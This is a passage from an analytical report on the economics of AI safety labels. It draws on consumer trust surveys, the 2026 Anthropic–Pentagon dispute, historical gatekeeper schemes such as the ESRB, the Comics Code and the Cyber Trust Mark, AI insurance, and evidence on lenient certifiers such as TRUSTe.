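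Nobody in the survey had to pay, and the estimate excludes cases where people chose neither plan. It therefore shows how users compare plans, but gives little indication of how many would buy a private plan at all.

Zou's other results show that the link between trust and market share can be weak. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Its share in coding, where it is popular, was 33%. A slightly larger fraction of users paid for Claude (34%) than for ChatGPT (32%), and only 18% paid for Gemini, but people pay for many things besides safety.

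About 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use. But people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, which would also explain the figures. Even if use does build trust, that trust probably rests on everyday performance rather than safety testing, which users cannot see.

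Trust may also affect the number of customers more than the price they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents for everyday life and work, each additional unit of trust in AI was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Among people who would pay, trust did not reliably predict the amount. This is a correlation between survey answers, but it resembles the supermarket result, where the label increased coffee sales at the same price and only sometimes supported a higher one.

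In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 participants a shopping task with real money at stake, which they could do with or without a personalised AI assistant. The assistant increased their immediate earnings, but it used personal data that might leak to a price-setting algorithm and cost them money later. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery, with no threat to privacy. When participants knew that the chance of a loss was exactly 30%, about half used the assistant in every group. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, people who faced a possible leak used the assistant significantly less than people who faced the lottery.

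Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round with a new AI system. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, so participants had a reason to bid honestly. On average, they bid more than the label was worth to them financially. Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign that verified labels need not put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

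This is the most encouraging result for an AI safety label, particularly since the risks of advanced AI are vague, like a chance "between 10% and 50%". But the label in the experiment was perfectly reliable, and participants knew it. Real labels are less reliable. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found mismatches between Apple's privacy labels and what apps do. They also cite field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy. In addition, a leak cost participants their own money within the same session, whereas a customer who pays for a more carefully tested model gets only a tiny part of the benefit if the testing prevents a disaster that would have harmed millions of other people.

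### The dispute over military use of Claude

In early 2026, customers had a chance to respond to a real safety promise. The US Defense Department demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) recounts that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February and that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

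Many consumers sided with Anthropic. Claude was first in the US App Store by Saturday. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the day after OpenAI's announcement and downloads fell 13%. The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026) cites a lower Sensor Tower figure, an average rise in uninstalls of 200% over several days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude had passed ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people were signing up each day.

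These dramatic numbers do not measure how much revenue moved. A fourfold rise in uninstalls could still be a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, and many new Claude users paid nothing. Some of Claude's growth also came before the break with the Pentagon. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* notes that the app ranked 131st at the end of January and was in the top 20 for much of February, before it reached No. 1.

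Someone who downloads a second assistant may also keep using the first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active users used an average of 2.8 AI platforms each, and only 17.6% used just one. Zou's figure of 7% for Claude dates from June, more than three months after the dispute began, but a single survey cannot show whether Claude's share had risen.

It is also unclear what consumers were rewarding. Axios reported that the Defense Department had agreed to limits in OpenAI's contract similar to those Anthropic wanted. Few app users would have compared the contracts, so Anthropic's public refusal probably influenced them more than any difference in the terms. If so, a certificate issued with little publicity for equally strong limits might have attracted very few customers.

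The government treated the limits as a defect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law did not support this, and that Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts.

Even so, the designation worried Anthropic's business customers. Metz, of Bloomberg News, reported that a lawyer for the company told a judge that more than 100 of them had contacted it with doubts about continuing. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, in The Standard, quotes court filings in which finance chief Krishna Rao warned that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was asking the court for urgent help, so it had a strong incentive to stress the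 damage. Rao's figure was a forecast, and the lawyer was counting customers with doubts, some of whom may have stayed.

Courts have since disagreed over whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In a related case in September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement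 of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its October share prospectus, the company still warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, no matter how the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A business customer could admire both of Anthropic's limits and still hesitate to buy Claude for fear of losing its own government work. In the developer's calculation, that hesitation belongs under *g*, the value of a gatekeeper's approval, which was negative here because the Pentagon penalised a safety promise. The consumers who signed up belong under *v*. The two effects are hard to compare in money, but they differ in how long they can last. An app ranking can change within a week, whereas the designation was still causing problems for Anthropic eight months later.

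### The trust cost of admitting AI use

Anthropic's refusal made the company look principled to many consumers. An "AI-made" mark often reflects badly on the person who used the AI. In 2025 Schilke and Reimann published 13 experiments on how people react when someone admits using AI for a piece of work. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and consistently found that people had less trust in those who disclosed it. A second-hand summary by the software vendor Datbot puts the fall in trust at 18% for an advertiser and 20% for a graphic designer, although the work was unchanged.

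The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. News faces a similar penalty. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments published as "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less".

People who use AI lose more trust when someone else exposes them than when they admit it, so they have some reason to be open, depending on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose a designer would lose 20 points of a client's trust by admitting AI use and 30 by being exposed. If the chance of exposure is *q*, a designer who stays silent loses 30*q* points on average, so admitting it is better only when *q* is above two thirds.

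A watermark raises *q* only if the client can test for it, and most clients cannot yet test for Claude's. If every client could, presumably more designers would admit using AI, and some would look for a tool that doesn't add a watermark. The ChatGPT users who objected to a watermark were worried about a real disadvantage.

The experiments measure trust, and a fall in trust does not always change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 participants, who all talked to the same flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a banner above the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, and some saw a banner that also warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The participants had chosen neither the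 chatbot nor the label, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have paid for an unlabelled version. But it suggests that a developer could keep most of its business even if a label hurt its reputation somewhat.

The penalty may also fade. Schilke and Reimann write, in an account of their research for the University of Arizona, that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more widespread and perhaps more reliable. If nearly everyone used AI for routine letters, recipients would learn little about a sender from a label on one. There is less reason to expect the penalty to fade in schoolwork or journalism, where readers care who did the thinking.

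### Readers benefit, but users pay

Teachers, clients and editors may learn something from a mark showing that a text is AI-made, but they are usually not the developer's customers for that text. Even if the mark were very useful to them, they would find it hard to pay for it, because each reader gains a little from each marked text, and the texts come from many developers the reader has no contract with. A reader who paid one developer to mark its output would also benefit everyone else who came across that output, so most readers would do better to free-ride and let others pay.

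Sometimes the customer who buys an AI tool also reads what it produces. An employer that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff also receives their reports, and may want to know which ones to check for invented facts. A university that buys access for its students also grades their work. For these customers *v* could be positive, even if the employees and students would prefer a tool without watermarks. The parents in ProMarket's proposal are in a similar position, since they pay for the product and care about the child who uses it. Certificates for children's chatbots are therefore more likely to recover their cost than watermarks sold to individual writers.

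Everyone else who reads AI-made text depends on an organisation the developer needs, such as a large employer, a publisher or an online platform, to insist on the mark.

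## Retailers, insurers and platforms that require a label

A gatekeeper can make a label profitable for a firm even if customers would not pay more for labelled products. Without a gatekeeper, the firm weighs the cost of the label against a small gain in sales or price. Once a large shop refuses unlabelled products, the firm weighs that cost against losing all its sales through the shop.

### How a refusal changes the sum

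Suppose a firm earns a profit of 100 a year. A label would cost it 5 and bring in 2 from customers who like it, so the firm would lose 3 by labelling. Then a chain of shops that provides 30 of its profit stops stocking unlabelled products. If the firm recovers half of that profit from customers who buy the product elsewhere, it loses 15 by staying unlabelled and 3 by labelling, so it is 12 better off with the label.

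The gatekeeper's approval, *g* in the developer's formula, is therefore worth

*g* = profit × *m* × (1 − *r*)

where *m* is the share of profit that comes through gatekeepers that refuse unlabelled products, and *r* is the fraction of that business the firm could win back through other channels.

A small gatekeeper can be enough to make a firm adopt a label. In the example, the firm would lose 3 by adopting the label, and it would lose as much if shops that bring in only 6% of its profit refused to sell its unlabelled product. But even a large gatekeeper can fail if customers can easily buy the product elsewhere. If the firm won back 95% of the lost business through its own website, the chain's refusal would cost it only 1.5, and it would do better to stay unlabelled.

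When a retailer refuses to stock unlabelled products, it also reduces *L*, the business that a labelled firm loses to unlabelled rivals, because shoppers cannot buy the rivals' products there.

Requiring a label can also cost a gatekeeper sales, since customers may buy the unlabeled product from a competitor. The requirement is easier to impose if competitors impose it too. Gatekeepers therefore have their own tipping point, but a handful of retailers can reach it more easily than hundreds of manufacturers can reach theirs.

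### Video game ratings

US Senate hearings on violent video games began in 1993, and in February 1994 Senator Joe Lieberman threatened to propose a federal commission to rate the games. The industry formed a trade association in April, and by September its Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) was rating games by age. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the system as voluntary, but all console makers require a rating, as do some American shops and online stores, including most major retailers.

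Console games cannot avoid this requirement. Nintendo's first American console, in 1985, contained a chip that blocked unlicensed games, and console makers have controlled what runs on their machines ever since. That puts *m* close to 1 and *r* close to 0. A few large retailers also dominated sales. Before 2006, members of one retailers' association, including Walmart and Target, accounted for about three quarters of a US market worth $10 billion a year. The Escapist attributes publishers' cooperation to money, since a game that Walmart and Best Buy won't stock is unlikely to sell.

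The rating itself is cheap by comparison. Game Developer reports that fees can exceed $10,000, depending on the studio's budget, and that nearly all major companies submit their games. For a game that earns $10 million from consoles and shops, a $10,000 fee is 0.1% of those earnings. A small studio that sells only through Steam, an online shop that does not require a rating, can skip the rating and avoid the fee.

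Game makers tended to use ESRB ratings only where shops or platforms required them. Arcade associations adopted their own coloured stickers in 1994. In 2007 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, noted that mobile phone game developers often did not seek ESRB ratings. They licensed their games directly to phone companies instead of selling them through shops. The ESRB and its foreign counterparts later created a shorter, questionnaire-based process for online games and apps, which Google Play and the console makers' online stores adopted. Apple's App Store kept its own age ratings.

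At least three ESRB raters assess each boxed game from the publisher's description and footage. They do not play it through, because that can take 50 hours or more, but the board tests many games after release. Publishers that mislead the board about a game's content face fines of up to $1 million, according to The Escapist, and the board may refuse to rate games from repeat offenders.

Shops in the ESRB Retail Council also agree to two visits a year from mystery shoppers, who test whether staff sell "Mature" games to children. In the survey for the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), game retailers enforced their age limits 80% of the time. In the FTC's next survey, 13% of underage shoppers bought a Mature game, while 38% bought an R-rated film on DVD and 47% bought an unrated one. These surveys measure sales to children, not how many unrated games shops stock. But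 the last figure shows that shops stocked unrated films, so a film studio could avoid its industry's ratings and still sell through shops, which a console game's publisher could not do.

Fear of Congress helped to start the ESRB, so demands from shops and console makers explain only part of its spread. They better explain why it has lasted. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that video games are protected speech and that states could not ban the sale of violent ones to children. That removed much of the legal threat, yet console makers still require the rating.

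### The Comics Code

American comics publishers had adopted a similar scheme 40 years earlier, and it eventually collapsed. In 1954, after Senate hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency, most publishers agreed to submit their comics to the Comics Code Authority, whose reviewers demanded cuts to gore, horror and sympathetic portrayals of crime. The authority had no legal power, but many of the wholesalers who supplied newsstands refused comics without its seal. EC Comics gave up its horror titles, which had featured in the hearings.

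Dell, the largest comics publisher, never joined the Comics Code. Wholesalers wanted the seal to avoid trouble with parents, but they carried Dell's comics without it because Dell was known for Disney characters and already had a wholesome reputation.

The seal mattered less once publishers could reach readers without it. In 1971 Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the seal because the authority objected to a story about drug abuse. The issues sold well, and the authority relaxed its rules the same year. During the 1970s specialist comic shops, which had older customers and did not ask for the seal, began buying directly from publishers. As these shops gained market share, a publisher could win back most of the business it lost at newsstands, so *r* rose and *g* shrank. Marvel abandoned the code in 2001. DC and Archie, the last major members, left in 2011.

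The seal stayed on many covers long after most publishers had stopped needing it. Companies can keep a cheap label for years out of habit, so a long membership list is poor evidence that gatekeepers still require it.

### Fire insurers and supermarkets

Wholesalers and game shops wanted to avoid public anger, while fire insurers wanted fewer claims. Underwriters Laboratories, a bureau insurers founded in 1894, published lists of electrical equipment that had passed its tests. Insurers could then charge more for a building with unlisted equipment or refuse to cover it. Mortgage lenders usually wanted the building insured, so manufacturers needed the listing even though the owner might know nothing about wiring.

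Insurers were also well placed to notice bad tests, since a listed device that kept starting fires would appear in their claims. Cities, and later federal workplace rules, began to require tested equipment too, so the near-universal use of such marks on American electrical goods today is partly due to law.

In 1997 a group of European supermarkets began work on EurepGAP, a common farm standard whose label most of their customers never saw. It covers matters such as pesticide use, hygiene and record-keeping. Food scares had damaged trust in shops, and under British law a retailer accused of selling unsafe food could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions. A certificate from an independent inspector helped to show this and saved each supermarket from sending its own inspectors to the same farms.

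The number of producers certified under EurepGAP, renamed GLOBALG.A.P. in 2007, grew from about 18,000 in 2004 to more than 200,000 by 2019. These counts do not show what share of farms joined, but the growth contrasts sharply with Fair Trade coffee, which had too few willing shoppers. EurepGAP did not depend on shoppers knowing or caring about it.

Growers typically had to pay for the certificate and any changes to the farm without receiving a higher price, and in Kenya many smallholders dropped out of the export trade because they could not afford to comply. A gatekeeper can make a label universal among its suppliers partly by driving out producers who cannot pay for it. Expensive AI audits could drive out small developers in the same way.

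### Government buyers

The US government helped the Energy Star label spread early on by buying labelled computers. The Environmental Protection Agency launched the label in 1992 for computers and monitors that used less power when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met its requirements, with some exceptions. The government was the world's largest computer buyer, and manufacturers had little reason to design a separate, more wasteful machine for other customers. By the end of the decade most new monitors and printers on the American market qualified.

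The sleep mode that earned the label was cheap to add, so the order did not have to overcome a large *c*. Checking also cost little, because for years the agency mostly relied on what manufacturers reported about their products' performance. Government investigators exposed this weakness with a covert test in 2010.

Public authorities can also use an existing label instead of writing their own standard. NTIA cites a comment that LEED, the green building rating, made information about buildings' environmental impact public and so gave lawmakers an objective standard they could tie building rules to.

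Apple reversed its withdrawal from an environmental label in 2012 after a public buyer objected. The label, EPEAT, is a register of electronics that meet environmental criteria, including how easily recyclers can take a product apart. A 2007 presidential order required federal agencies to choose EPEAT products for at least 95% of their purchases in the categories the register covered. In June 2012 Apple asked EPEAT to remove 39 of its products. When the news came out in early July, San Francisco officials announced that city departments would stop buying Apple computers. On 13 July Bob Mansfield, Apple's head of hardware engineering, called the withdrawal a mistake and said that all eligible products were back on the register.

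San Francisco bought few Macs, and Mansfield mentioned disappointed customers rather than lost sales, so nobody outside Apple can tell how much the purchasing rules mattered. Schools, universities and federal agencies together were a much larger market than one city. Large buyers can keep a company on a register without making the register stricter. Apple gave up little by returning, because EPEAT decided that autumn that its newest laptop met the standard, despite critics' complaints that the glued-in battery made it hard to recycle.

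### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has spent more than three years preparing a similar label for connected household devices, such as baby monitors and security cameras. Buyers cannot judge how easily a hacker could break into such devices. The White House announced the US Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, adopted the main rules in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) made the scheme voluntary. The FCC had argued that the scheme would succeed only if government and industry worked together willingly.

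SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in January that Amazon and Best Buy supported the mark and that the first labelled products should arrive later that year. Supporting a label is much easier than refusing to stock products without it. However, White House adviser Anne Neuberger told reporters that the government would buy only labelled devices from 2027, to "prime the pump", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

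President Trump kept the idea in his June 2025 order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*. The order gave the officials who write federal purchasing rules a year to take steps towards requiring the mark, by 4 January 2027, on consumer connected devices that companies sell to the government.

The FCC paused the programme the same month. It had chosen UL Solutions, the commercial successor to the fire insurers' laboratory, as lead administrator. Neenan (2026) reports that the FCC was worried about the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew in August 2025, according to an FCC notice, and UL Solutions stepped down in December. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator in April 2026 (FCC, 2026).

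In August 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* added two more certifiers, but none of the conditionally approved certifiers could award the label yet. The FCC first had to adopt standards and testing procedures, and then each certifier had to gain accreditation for them. The government offered no money, and the certifiers must share the lead administrator's costs and accept the risk of a loss.

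The Cyber Trust Mark's security requirements, tests and public register of products were still unsettled at the end of October, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The FCC had just asked for comments on other matters, including the label's design and how to handle products that no longer comply. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) gives 23 December as the deadline for replies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes labelled products will be on sale by then.

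In early December 2026, manufacturers still had no way to earn the mark, so government suppliers will be unable to meet the January deadline. A gatekeeper cannot usefully require a label that nobody can get, because it would have to refuse every product.

The certifier caused most of the delay, so it is weak evidence about whether retailers or manufacturers want the mark. Manufacturers have reasons to hesitate, though. Wiley notes that the FCC declined to shield participants from lawsuits, so a company that advertises a secure camera could be sued if someone hacks it. A committee of stakeholders wanted certificates to last five years to limit the burden on manufacturers, but FCC staff prefer three because threats change quickly. The legal risk and the shorter term both raise *c*, which makes a firm refusal by a large buyer more important.

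The ESRB, by comparison, was operating five months after its trade association formed. Its task was easier because a publisher can describe a violent scene on a form, while checking a device's security requires laboratory tests.

### What the successful gatekeepers had in common

The labels that spread had a few gatekeepers who controlled much of the access to customers, and many producers could not easily sell without them. The gatekeepers had their own reasons to care about the label, and they could easily check for it on a box or a published list, even when the inspection behind it was expensive.

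| Label | Gatekeeper | Its own reason to care | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | Console makers and large shops | Angry parents, threat of regulation | PC games sold online, early phone games |
| Comics Code | Newsstand wholesalers | Angry parents | Specialist shops, from the 1970s |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers | Paid for fire damage | Going without insurance |
| GLOBALG.A.P. | European supermarkets | Food scares and legal liability | Selling in other markets |
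| Energy Star, early years | US federal agencies | Electricity bills and energy policy | Selling only to private customers |
| EPEAT | Public buyers | Environmental targets | Selling only to private customers |
| Cyber Trust Mark | Federal agencies, planned for 2027 | Risk of cyberattack | Selling only to private customers |

Energy Star and EPEAT spread even though manufacturers could have made compliant products only for the buyers that required the label. Manufacturers sell the same products to public and private customers, so a buyer with a modest share of the market could influence the design sold to everyone. The same could happen with AI, since retraining a model for one customer costs far more than applying one safety measure to all customers. It is less likely where a developer can meet a single buyer's requirement by changing a setting or a contract.

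### Corporate customers

Large companies already turn away some AI suppliers, mostly over data security. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how a supplier protects customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. A bank that sends its customers' records to a chatbot has good reason to require a report, because it would be held responsible for a leak, and its purchasing department only has to ask for the document. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports.

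ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, was published only in December 2023. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses obtained certificates in late 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Some buyers have begun to require certification, including Microsoft, which asks for it from suppliers whose AI systems have the most sensitive uses. Companies seldom publish their purchasing terms, so these requirements are hard to count, but buyers still seem to ask suppliers about certification more often than they require it.

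Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards are the most promising practical way to govern AI, and note that companies adopt them mainly because of market forces rather than government orders. For SOC 2, much of that pressure comes from purchasing departments, but these departments are protecting their own companies. Mueller and Yoo distinguish technical standards, which can set uniform safety tests for a product, from management standards, which cover an organisation's structures and processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a developer could have an orderly process for assessing risk, pass the audit, and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

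A corporate customer has much less reason to reject a model over that harm than over a possible leak of its own data, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Cloud marketplaces and app stores

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to many developers' models through their cloud services. They could therefore require safety labels for AI models, somewhat as console makers required ratings for games, but they have not made an outside safety certificate a general condition of listing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon both offered it to customers within about ten days. Microsoft said it had run its own safety tests first. A platform's own tests may keep out some dangerous models, but they give developers no reason to earn a label that other buyers could recognise.

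Refusing a popular model would also cost a cloud company revenue from computing, and customers could often get the model elsewhere. Developers sell access directly, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines, so *r* in the formula is high. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, which gives these cloud companies a financial interest in those developers.

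App stores refuse products without certain labels. Google Play requires an age rating, which developers obtain through a questionnaire the ESRB helped create. Apple requires an age rating and a summary of how the app uses personal data. These requirements cost the stores little because developers fill in the forms themselves. Neither store requires independent certification that the model behind a chatbot is safe.

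App stores could probably require a label for children's chatbots without much difficulty. Parents complain to app stores, as they did to newsstands and game shops, so the stores have their own reason to require one. Phones, particularly iPhones, are also fairly closed to apps from outside the store. But most chatbots also work in a web browser, so a developer removed from a store would keep some of its users. Removal would not affect business customers who connect to a model through their own software.

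### Insurers

Many insurers have started by excluding AI from ordinary policies, though they might seem likely to take on the role that fire insurers once played. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

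A blanket exclusion gives companies no added reason to get a label, because it removes cover from carefully tested and poorly tested systems alike. An exclusion could encourage labelling if a certificate let a company buy the cover back, and a few specialist firms have begun to offer something close to this. Armilla, whose policies are backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring its performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

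These insurers can refuse to cover a system that fails their assessment, but its developer can still sell it because few customers require AI cover the way mortgage lenders require fire insurance. Until more customers require it, *m* remains small.

AI accidents are also harder to insure than most fires. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are independent, an insurer should expect about 100 claims, or $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $10 million. Premiums of $130 million would almost always be enough. But suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and one fault would hit them all. The expected loss is still $100 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The same premiums would leave the insurer bankrupt if the fault occurred.

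A single fire could destroy much of a city, but fire insurers could limit how many buildings they covered in one district. An AI insurer could similarly limit how many customers using the same model it covers. That would protect the insurer but reduce its influence over the most widely used models, where a safety label would matter most.

The largest developers may go without enough insurance, since a company that can raise billions of dollars does not need an insurer's approval to release a model. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers were reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar claims that OpenAI and Anthropic might face, and that both companies had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

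### Government purchasing

US agencies generally refuse cloud services that lack authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services. An AI developer can seek authorisation itself or sell its model through a cloud company that already has it. FedRAMP is backed by law and, like SOC 2, covers the security of data and computer systems.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include "unbiased AI" requirements in their contracts for language models, covering truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Suppliers can meet these requirements with documents about their models and do not need an independent safety certificate.

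Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes that the government give developers that show leadership in safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using certified AI services. A $100 subscription would then cost $90, which could attract a customer who was undecided between two models, but not one who thought the uncertified model was worth $20 more. The credit therefore works like a higher *v*, whereas an uncertified developer would lose all federal business if agencies refused to buy from it.

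Both proposals depend on a certificate that reflects actual safety. Arbel acknowledges that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could look safer by building a more capable system. He suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. The Cyber Trust Mark example is a reason to settle the tests and choose the certifier before setting a date for the purchasing rule.

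He cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading AI company. The government used its power as a customer against a developer that insisted on safety limits. A purchasing rule could make a safety label spread quickly, but developers would have to trust that the next administration would not penalise them for carrying it.

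## Whether the certifier can be believed

Buyers and gatekeepers who rely on a label must trust its certifier, because they can seldom repeat the tests themselves. In many schemes, including SOC 2, the firm that wants the certificate chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that fails too many applicants may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

### How leniency ruins a label

Suppose 80 out of 100 AI developers are careful, and all 100 apply to a strict certifier that passes 95% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. The label goes to 76 careful developers and 4 careless ones. A buyer who picks a labelled developer has a 95% chance of getting a careful one, compared with 80% when picking at random from all 100.

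If the certifier starts passing 90% of careless applicants to keep their business, 76 of the 94 labelled developers will be careful. That is 81%, compared with 80% of all developers, so buyers learn almost nothing from the label. Once buyers notice, they stop paying extra for it, and careful developers that can earn trust in other ways stop paying for the certificate. If half the careful developers no longer apply, the label goes to 38 careful developers and 18 careless ones. Only 68% of labelled developers are then careful, compared with 95% of unlabelled ones (42 of 44), so buyers would do better to choose developers without the label.

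Fear of exposure gives certifiers a reason to be honest. Suppose a certifier has *n* equally valuable clients. It would lose a client by failing it, but would lose all of them if the public found out that it had passed one that deserved to fail. It would therefore gain from being lenient if the chance of exposure were below 1/*n*. A chance above 5% would keep a certifier with 20 clients honest, while a certifier with four clients would need a chance above 25%.

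Certifiers have less reason to fear exposure when quality is hidden, because they are unlikely to be caught. The fear is also weaker if several certifiers award the same label, because buyers may blame the label for a scandal without knowing which certifier caused it.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's programs on a test computer to look for spyware.

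| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. One TRUSTe member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and the address that testers gave it received 485 emails a week.

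The seal's early members were better. Edelman found old membership lists and looked up how the same sites did in SiteAdvisor's tests. None of the 28 members from January 1998 was untrustworthy. The share was 1.8% for the January 2000 list and 3.4% for January 2006. (He had to assume that sites had not changed over the years, and these lists are not limited to popular sites, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

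TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In ten years it revoked two certificates.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. But turning away 12% of applicants does not show that the rest were better than sites that never applied. TRUSTe had a stronger defence, which was that the seal covered only the handling of personal data, though visitors probably thought it promised more. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules.

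A later FTC case supports Edelman's doubts about enforcement. In 2014 the agency accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

Edelman suggests that such an uninformative seal survived because some users learn slowly and others never learn, so the good reputation of the first members continues to benefit later ones. Websites can measure this benefit by showing the seal to only some visitors, and hundreds renewed the seal each year. A label can therefore remain profitable for its members long after it has stopped informing buyers.

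Few sites held the stricter BBBOnLine seal. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business-funded body that handles customer complaints, and detailed evaluations led to a backlog. The program had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants. Three of 287 member sites were bad, which looked better than average, but the sample is too small to be sure.

### Auditors that factories could not choose

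An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing who picks and pays the auditor makes audits more honest. Since 1996 the state has required certain polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. An audit firm could work for the same factory no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

In practice, hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

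Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
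3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

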